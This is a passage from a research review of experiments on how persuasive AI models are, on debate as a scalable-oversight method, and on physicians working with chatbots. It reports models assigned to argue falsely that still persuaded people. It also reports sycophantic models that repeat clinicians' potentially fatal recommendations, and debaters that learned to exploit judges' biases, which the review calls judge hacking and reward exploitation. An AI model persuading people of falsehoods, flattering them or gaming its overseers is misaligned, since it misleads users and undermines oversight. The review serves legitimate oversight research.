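| Participant confident and right, hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| Participant confident and right, hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |

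The first two rows come from separate experiments with GPT-4.5. The rest come from a third experiment with 420 students, which assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people followed an advisor with a good record much more often than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the advisor argued for a wrong answer on the fifth question in every group. Participants had been about 95 per cent sure of the right answer, so every switch in the last four rows is a corruption. Feedback protected people from the advisor that had always been wrong, but it seems to have made them more vulnerable to the one that had always been right. Corruption by that advisor was 67 per cent with feedback and 38 per cent without. With about 50 people in each group, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

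Those 67 per cent were being reasonable, because the advisor had just been right four times out of four, including on two questions they had confidently got wrong. A person who learns from feedback that an AI is reliable will catch fewer of its remaining mistakes unless she also learns which kinds of question it gets wrong, and four conversations are too few to learn that.

Even without feedback, people noticed some of the false arguments. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, the advisor persuaded 81 per cent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a wrong one. But people who had resisted its wrong arguments were no more sceptical of it on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.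 In the first experiment, participants who had feedback did conclude this, rating the advisor that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Yet 61 per cent of them still followed it on a question they were unsure about. Participants with feedback also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

A hint was a single message that named an answer without giving a reason. In the third experiment, conversation persuaded 42 per cent of people on the fifth question, and hints persuaded 17 per cent. The AI therefore changed people's minds much more through its arguments than simply by disagreeing.

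The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. Over all conversations, including those in which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start, people ended up with the model's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent of the time. A good record made only the model more persuasive. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time, compared with 51 and 45 per cent for human advisors. The human advisors often gave poor explanations even for right answers, such as one who claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

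### When true arguments have an advantage

To test whether models are more persuasive when they are right, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from the model's record whether it was right. The models persuaded participants 81 per cent of the time when arguing for true answers and 71 per cent of the time when arguing for false ones. The size of this gap depended on how sure participants were beforehand.

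| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 82% |
| 90% | 77% | 60% |

Using a statistical model fitted to the conversations, the researchers estimated that arguing for the truth gave the AI almost no advantage with people who were 50 per cent sure, but a 17-point advantage with those who were 90 per cent sure. They also estimated that confident people were much harder to persuade than unsure people when they were right, but changed their minds nearly as often when they were wrong. One would expect this if confident people who are right usually know something they can use to test the AI's argument.

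The result may explain why Costello and colleagues found that truth had no advantage on average, since they had asked people for theories they were unsure about. It is also worrying for people who consult an AI because they don't know the answer.

Confident people don't gain much either. In these experiments, 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. If an AI disputed 100 such answers, 55 right and 45 wrong, then at the rates in the second row it would correct 35 of the wrong ones and turn 33 of the right ones wrong. Accuracy would rise from 55 to only 57 per cent.

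The advantage appeared only in conversation. When the advisor gave hints and participants had no feedback, they switched to true answers 25 per cent of the time and to false ones 32 per cent of the time. Being true did not by itself make an answer more attractive, so something in the conversation must have revealed the weakness of the false ones.

The models gave up their assigned answer in 8 per cent of the conversations in which it was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. One question was about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Models assigned to argue that it reaches half its day-10 size on day 5, when the right answer is day 9, gave up that claim 54 per cent of the time. Without the conversations in which a model gave up its answer, the average advantage of truth in the pooled data falls just short of statistical significance, but the effect of confidence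 becomes stronger.

On the last question of the fourth experiment, human advisors persuaded 65 per cent of people when they argued for a true answer and 33 per cent when they argued for a false one. GPT-5 persuaded 78 and 63 per cent. The gap was larger for humans, but the difference between the two gaps is not statistically significant. Much of the human gap came from advisors who had to argue against their own first answer. They succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26 per cent if it was false. People may therefore find it hard to defend something they think is false, which would protect their listeners. GPT-5 was better than the human advisors at arguing for false answers.

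### The number of claims

The AI may have succeeded partly because it can supply far more facts, or apparent facts, than a person can. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They gave the models various strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence. The number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between the experimental conditions.

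Political questions have no correct answer, but the claims that support an opinion can be true or false. The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to provide facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The models seem to make more false claims because they make so many claims, and not because false claims persuade people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

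This evidence doesn't show whether the claims cause the persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing this by slowing the AI down. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the political issues, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second and shifted opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale.

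The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap only slightly. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. It also gave people more time to think of objections, so the drop in claims may not be the only reason the lead disappeared.

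Conversations in these experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims is about one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for people to check them. The share of claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

That seems to conflict with the finding that an instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The two results can both hold if accuracy limits what the model can argue more than it affects what listeners believe. A model that has to stick to the facts has less material for a false theory than for a true one, even if its listeners can't tell the difference. In that case, protection has to come mainly from developers rather than listeners.

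Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on wording. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more than human persuaders did, and people complied more with persuaders who used such words. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that their AI used fewer of these words than the humans and was still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a quick quiz, but it can't explain the AI's advantage in general.

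When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

### Less arguing back

People may also resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their opinions more.

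Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something whose mind they can't change. Many participants in pilot studies described an AI's position as fixed or hard-coded. This is often untrue, as when the students talked GPT-4 Turbo out of its wrong answers. Other beliefs about AI could have the same effect. According to Stanford (2025), a study by Tormala and Lu found that people are more open to opposing messages labeled as coming from an AI because they think an AI is better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

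The same model wrote the replies in both groups, so the label must have caused the difference. Jones and colleagues found no sign of a label effect in their own data. About half of the people with a human advisor thought their advisor was an AI, and they were no easier to persuade than the rest. But they had formed that belief themselves, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one.

Tomaino's questions have no right answers, so the experiments can't show whether arguing back makes people more accurate. It plausibly does, because the truth advantage appeared only in conversation. If people tell an AI why they disagree, it may correct itself or have to defend a weak point.

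### Conversational style

A friendly, tailored reply can make even absurd information more believable. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Liao and Sundar in which 477 people each asked one question of what they believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

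Some participants also saw a small warning that the information might be wrong, and others could click a button to check it. The warning alone did not reduce trust. Nearly half of those who could check did so, and trust fell only among them. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, which could explain part of the drop. Because the assistant was always wrong, as in the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, the experiment can't show whether checking would also help people keep trusting correct answers.

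### What these experiments leave open about ordinary assistants

When researchers assign the AI's answers, they decide how often it is wrong and on which questions. An ordinary assistant is wrong less often, and its mistakes are probably concentrated on questions that are hard for people too. People may therefore find those mistakes harder to spot than the false answers in an experiment, many of which a knowledgeable person could refute.

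In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the true answer was almost always the one that the model would have given if asked neutrally. The models might therefore have argued better for their own answers, whether or not these were true. If so, an ordinary assistant that is honestly mistaken would argue better for its mistake, because its mistake is also its own answer. It would also have no better answer to fall back on when someone objected. The results for human advisors provide some evidence that truth itself helps. They argued for true answers about as successfully when they had first got the question wrong (57 per cent) as when they had got it right (55 per cent).

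An ordinary assistant can also change sides, though reports differ on whether it tends to yield or push harder when users object. MIT Sloan quotes Hila Lifshitz, a co-author of the study *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, who describes systems like GPT-4 as affirming users at first and "escalating persuasion when challenged". The assistant's response may depend on the model and on how users object, as it did in the tests of sycophancy.

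In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied advice from a model that had not been assigned a side. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and the rest had no discussion. Participants rated the model's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, but average donations did not differ significantly between the groups. They were £26 after talking to the model, £28 after talking to a person and £30 without a discussion.

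The model had largely adapted to the people it was advising. It affirmed their plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisors. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. But the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £37, almost the same as the £36 that human advisors suggested.

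## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

When a single AI argues for a wrong answer, listeners have to find the flaws in its argument themselves, and in the persuasion experiments they often failed to. In a debate, an opposing AI can point out those flaws and anything the first AI left out.

### How debate is meant to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and each system learns to win.

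In one of their examples, two systems debate where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. The first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. Each system picks the reply that most damages the other's case, so the judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places.

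The method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Counting prime numbers shows how this could be true even when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. Suppose a system says there are 80,000 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. The judge can't count them. But the system must also say how many are below 500,000, and its opponent then says which half has the wrong count. They keep halving the range until, after about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

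Few questions divide up so neatly, so we need experiments to find out whether lying is harder in practice. The original proposal doesn't require either system to lie, and both may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign the right answer to one debater and the wrong answer to the other, to see which wins. They compare debate with consultancy, where they assign a single adviser the wrong answer half the time.

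### Early tests with a hidden text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Most of the human debaters belonged to a university debating team. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and judges could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

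| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, the ten-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). There was no such difference with GPT-4, partly because it was bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent if it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time.

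In about half of the human consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence. In 46 per cent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in a third the judge had stopped too early.

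Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit from debate on questions of this kind. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) points out that those debates lasted only one or two rounds and that the judges had some time to look at the story themselves.

Later results also depended on what the judges could see, according to the literature review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), the judges could not see the text, and debates between strong language models helped weaker judges. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also used tasks without a hidden text, and on those tasks debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly.

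When debaters can read a text hidden from the judge, they always have something to tell the judge, and marked quotations let the judge trust at least part of what they say. Without a hidden text, debaters help only if they know more than the judge, and the judge has to decide which of their claims to believe. This is closer to the position of someone supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

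### Debate without a hidden text

Carro and colleagues tested debate under these harder conditions in experiments with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic airliners, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded research into them and then gave up on them.

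Each judge first said which of two general claims they believed, for example that someone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one has. The researchers kept the numbers of judges with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal, to observe changes from wrong to right answers as well as from right to wrong. Each judge then chose between two specific statements. Some judges next read a three-round debate between two copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement. All the judges then chose between the two statements again.

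In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Two more groups read debates and answered again before starting a discussion, so their answers at that point are further tests of debate alone. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the percentages Carro and colleagues report.

| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
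|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 of 61 | 7 of 66 |
| Debate, before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 of 52 | 14 of 53 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The largest of the three rises was 16 points, in the main group, with a 95 per cent interval of about 7 to 26 points. Over all 324 people who read a debate, accuracy rose by 10 points, from 48 to 59 per cent, with an interval of about 5 to 16. For consultancy, the interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 12.

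Debate did better than consultancy because it led people to abandon fewer right answers. It corrected 35 per cent of wrong answers, slightly less than the 41 per cent for consultancy. But people who read a debate gave up 16 per cent of their right answers, while people who talked to a consultant gave up 44 per cent. The opposing debater may not be the only reason for this difference, because debate judges read a finished transcript and consultancy judges took part in a conversation.

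Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the main debate group. After a debate, confidence was some guide to accuracy. Judgments made with confidence of at least 75 were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judgments in that analysis.

Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58 per cent of the time, with an interval of 49 to 67, so it is unclear whether they learned anything that applied beyond the debated statement. Even on the debated statements, judges remained much less accurate than those in the hidden-text experiment.

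### Votes and discussions among judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. To test voting, they took 216 people who had already judged debates alone, sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted.

| Rule | Groups right before debate | Groups right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% |
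| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Weighting by confidence gave the best result in any of the human experiments, but it beat a simple majority by only two groups out of 72. The interval for the 65.3 per cent result is about 54 to 76 per cent.

The groups gained more than their members, whose own accuracy rose by 13 points. One would expect this from majority voting, because debate had moved the average judge from just below 50 per cent accuracy to just above it. If three independent judges are each right 45 per cent of the time, their majority is right 43 per cent of the time, but raising each judge's accuracy to 60 per cent raises the majority's to 65 per cent.

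Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. The 127 people in the second row of the earlier table talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute. Six people switched from a wrong answer to a right one and seven did the reverse, so accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. They had all just read the same debate, so they probably had few new facts to share.

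The other 105 people each discussed the debate with two language models, which argued for opposite statements. Nine people switched from a wrong answer to the right one and six switched from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent. An increase this small could easily be due to chance.

### Panels of language models

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in training, so developers may want language models to do most of the judging. The models that Carro and colleagues tested could already answer many of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though that drop may be due to chance.

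To study how models handle mistaken beliefs, the researchers told some to hold the right general belief and others the wrong one. The models then read a debate and discussed it in panels. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent during the discussion. When they were allowed to disagree, it stayed at about 50 per cent.

The models tended to switch to the majority's answer, much as people in an information cascade follow earlier answers. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed its answer when no consensus was required.

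| Panel | Minority judge was right and gave way | Minority judge was wrong and gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges with the wrong answer. In mixed panels, those with the wrong answer did so more often, though only the panels of seven provide clear evidence that mixing models made a difference. In panels of three copies of one model, minority judges who were right abandoned their answer more often even though they had been slightly more confident than those who were wrong.

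The mistaken beliefs came from instructions, and some models may have stuck to a wrong answer because they were following those instructions. Each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, including a religion and a political affiliation, so the benefit could have come from the personas instead of the models.

### Contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people hold strong views, whereas people in Carro and colleagues' experiments had little reason to care whether supersonic airliners existed. The participants were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants.

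| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. Consultancy made the mainstream judges less accurate, even though their general beliefs agreed with the science. Those beliefs don't settle every specific claim. For example, someone who is sure that masks work may still be unsure whether home-made cloth masks are worse than surgical ones at blocking the virus, and a consultant can persuade them either way.

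As in Carro and colleagues' results, debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. The judges who had been least confident abandoned 12 per cent of their right answers after debate and 41 per cent after consultancy. They corrected 62 per cent of their wrong answers after debate and 54 per cent after consultancy, but that difference could be chance.

Debate also left people better calibrated. The average squared error of their stated confidence was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said 50 per cent would have had an error of 0.25, which is lower than people's average after consultancy.

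There were 448 sessions of each kind, but only 68 people, who each judged several claims, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 448 separate judges. It is uncertain whether debate's advantage over consultancy was really larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics (p = 0.13).

### Comparison with an ordinary assistant

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. But an ordinary chatbot is usually wrong much less than half the time, which makes consultancy harder to beat.

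In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a consultant argued for the right answer and 37 per cent of the time after one argued for the wrong answer. With debate, they were right 70 per cent of the time. If judges responded in the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultation would match debate once the consultant was right about 70 per cent of the time. With an even more reliable consultant, judges would be more accurate on average than with debate, but they would still be right on only 37 per cent of the questions the consultant got wrong.

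*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more realistic case with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. A model's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the rest. The researchers found no significant overall benefit, and neither group did better than the model alone.

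However, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. They were also less inclined to follow the model. After the conversation, the odds they gave to its original answer were about three times as high as before, compared with five times in the other group. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of wrong answers, but they note that Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with language models as judges.

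Across both groups, people gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those cases, the model happened to argue for the right answer this time. In 40 others, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several questions. A model that is consistently wrong would give them fewer such clues.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer to each question and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The list may have been part of the problem, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely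 to help.

Doing research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can rest on many true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73 per cent of the time. The best two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, though two others scored below 60. With only ten people, the comparison is rough, but GPT-4's answers seem to have added little to what people could find for themselves.

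These results also raise a problem for debate. A judge who knows or can guess which answer the AI under supervision favours may believe that answer before the debate begins. Experiments that randomly assign answers to the debaters avoid this bias, but a supervisor may not be able to avoid it.

### Debaters that exploit a judge's biases

Irving and colleagues themselves worried that a debater could win by telling judges what they already believe. Training makes this more likely, because systems that learn by winning will learn to use any bias that reliably decides debates. Researchers call this judge hacking, and it can happen even if nobody intends it.

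Some of the language models that judged debates in Carro and colleagues' experiments had an easily exploited bias. The small open model Gemma-3-4B was right 68 per cent of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27 per cent when it came second, so a debater could win just by speaking first. Human biases are less crude, but in Michael and colleagues' experiment, human judges' own false intuitions contributed to 29 per cent of the wrong verdicts in debates.

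The human experiments don't show how serious the problem would be, because the debaters had not trained against their human judges. Carro and colleagues cite training experiments with mixed results. In one, debaters made a weaker AI judge more accurate on mathematical problems but also learned to hack it. In another, models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models given standard training with AI feedback.

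When debaters become more persuasive, the honest one does too, so the liar need not gain an advantage. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with stronger consultants, which argue without an opponent. Jones and colleagues suggest that the advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as a single AI becomes more persuasive. It is still unknown whether an opponent can fully make up for this.

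One proposed defence is to use a jury whose members have different biases, so that no single trick misleads most of them. Suppose three judges each have a bias that misleads them in 30 per cent of debates. If the biases are unrelated, the majority is wrong in only 22 per cent. If all three have the same bias, the majority is wrong in 30 per cent, and adding more judges with that bias doesn't help.

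The results from panels of language models partly fit this reasoning. Seven copies of the same model did not reach significantly more accurate final verdicts than three. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent. It lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies by about three points, though that drop may be chance. But Carro and colleagues did not test votes by mixed panels, and none of their debaters was trying to exploit a known bias.

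A diverse jury also can't remove a bias that nearly everyone shares. On questions where most people are confidently wrong, a debater arguing for the popular answer could persuade judges with very different backgrounds. Irving and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to know which questions people can't judge reliably, so that nobody treats those verdicts as settled.

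## Trials with physicians and results from working clinics

Most people in the debate and persuasion experiments knew little about the questions they judged. Doctors know much more about theirs, so they are more likely to notice an AI's mistakes, but they also start with more right answers that an AI could persuade them to abandon.

### Physicians with an ordinary chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. These were unpublished cases from real patients, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google. The graders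 did not know who had used GPT-4.

Physicians had a median score of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, so the physicians would have scored much higher by copying its answers.

However, the physicians may never have seen answers as good as those GPT-4 gave when tested alone, because the researchers had refined the prompt for that test, while the physicians wrote their own. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from physicians rejecting good advice and how much from not getting it.

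### Separate answers and a comparison

A year later, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same six cases and scoring system with 70 physicians in *From tool to teammate*. They instructed GPT-4 to follow a fixed procedure for working with the physicians.

1. In the AI-first group, physicians pasted in the case and read the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the AI-second group, they wrote their answers with their usual resources, then pasted in both the case and their answers.
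2. The AI compared the two sets of answers in a table, with comments for and against each diagnosis. (This step was optional in the AI-first group.)
3. Physicians could discuss the case with the AI before submitting their final answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI first | 85% |
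| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups scored higher than physicians working without AI (augmentation), but neither scored higher than the AI alone. The paper gives the AI's own score as 90 per cent in the abstract and 87 per cent in the results, and the table uses the 87 per cent figure.

The AI-second group scored 75 per cent before they saw the AI's analysis, so some of their gain could have come from taking a second look at the case. That effect is probably small, since the medical students in Sheffer and colleagues' experiment hardly improved when they answered twice without discussion.

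Everett and colleagues credit their procedure for the better result, because unaided physicians and the AI alone each scored almost the same in both trials. But physicians were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and those in the later trial had more experience with AI. The results are also closer than they look, because the AI-second group's gain of 6.8 points is within the range that Goh and colleagues could not rule out.

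The difference between AI-first and AI-second could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference much smaller than 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most for the patient.

The AI-second group answered its 146 cases before and after seeing the AI's analysis, and each case could earn up to four points for these decisions. After the group saw the analysis, scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8 per cent). Since 61 cases already had full marks, scores rose in more than half of the 85 cases where they could. The gains totalled 102 points and the losses 13.

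The trial can't show how much the open discussion contributed. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians sent the AI only the required case and answers, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its analysis.

### Models that repeat the doctor's opinion

In the AI-second group, the physician first answered independently, but the AI received that answer along with the case, so its own answer was not independent. Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering the physician's input. To find out whether it did, they compared physicians' first answers with the model's lists in 29 cases from each group.

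| Overlap with the physician's answers | AI second | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| All three diagnoses in the AI's list | 48% | 3% |
| All next steps in the AI's list | 52% | 24% |

The AI-first column shows how much overlap to expect when the model has not seen the physician's answers. The sample covers only two of the six patients, but the gap for diagnoses is far too large to be chance. Physicians in the AI-second group therefore often saw their own diagnoses repeated in a supposedly independent analysis. Anyone who took this as confirmation would count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

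This may help explain why the AI-first group made better decisions. Its physicians received an analysis that their mistakes had not influenced. They may also have anchored on the AI, but that would usually have helped them, since the AI was more accurate than they were.

In a larger test without live doctors, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some models ran with several amounts of reasoning, making 21 versions in total. Each version analysed the cases alone and then with a clinician's notes. Expert notes listed the correct diagnosis among the possibilities, while misleading notes left it out and recommended next steps that could harm the patient. The researchers always told the models to do their own analysis.

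Expert notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to include the correct diagnosis, though some of that gain came from copying the notes. Misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to include it, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 78 per cent of the recommendations that expert raters thought could lead to death, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. A recommendation counted as repeated if it appeared in any of 20 runs.

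The models then chose a diagnosis and received a clinician's argument for a different one. Lopez and colleagues measured how often an argument for the right diagnosis changed a model's wrong answer, and how often an argument for a plausible but wrong diagnosis changed a right answer.

| Model | Wrong diagnoses corrected | Right diagnoses abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
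| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost anything, so a doctor would learn little from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning kept nearly all its right answers but also most of its wrong ones.

Which version of GPT-5 is better depends on how often the doctor is right when the doctor and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 cases and exactly one of them is right each time. If the doctor is right on 60, GPT-5 would end up right on about 74 without reasoning and 53 with it. If the doctor is right on only 20, the figures are 61 and 80. The two versions do equally well when the doctor is right about 40 per cent of the time. The reasoning version, which changes its answer less readily, is therefore the better partner for a doctor who is usually wrong when they disagree, but a poor one for a specialist.

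Explaining a wrong diagnosis, rather than only asserting it, may also make one model more likely to accept it and another less likely. GPT-5, run without reasoning, abandoned its right answer 46 per cent of the time when clinicians gave reasons for a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 per cent when they only asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way 43 per cent of the time to reasons and 74 per cent to a bare assertion.

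### Ways to reduce the copying

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies. More reasoning by the model reduced the effect of misleading notes from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4 for GPT-5, but made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

A simpler remedy was to tell the model that the clinician was unsure, with a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning", or inexperienced. The researchers tried each message, and both together, on three models. GPT-5 without reasoning had listed the right diagnosis 75.5 per cent of the time on its own and 65.1 per cent after misleading notes. All three versions of the message closed this gap, and the models still benefited as much from expert notes. But the messages didn't reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal recommendations. It repeated 41 per cent of them without a message and between 37 and 52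 per cent with one.

The third remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Averaged over all the models, this cut the share of potentially fatal recommendations that got through from 32 to 5 per cent. The filter kept 73 per cent of the experts' helpful recommendations. It works because many models repeated harmful suggestions only occasionally. It helps less with a model such as GPT-4o, which repeated many harmful suggestions in most runs.

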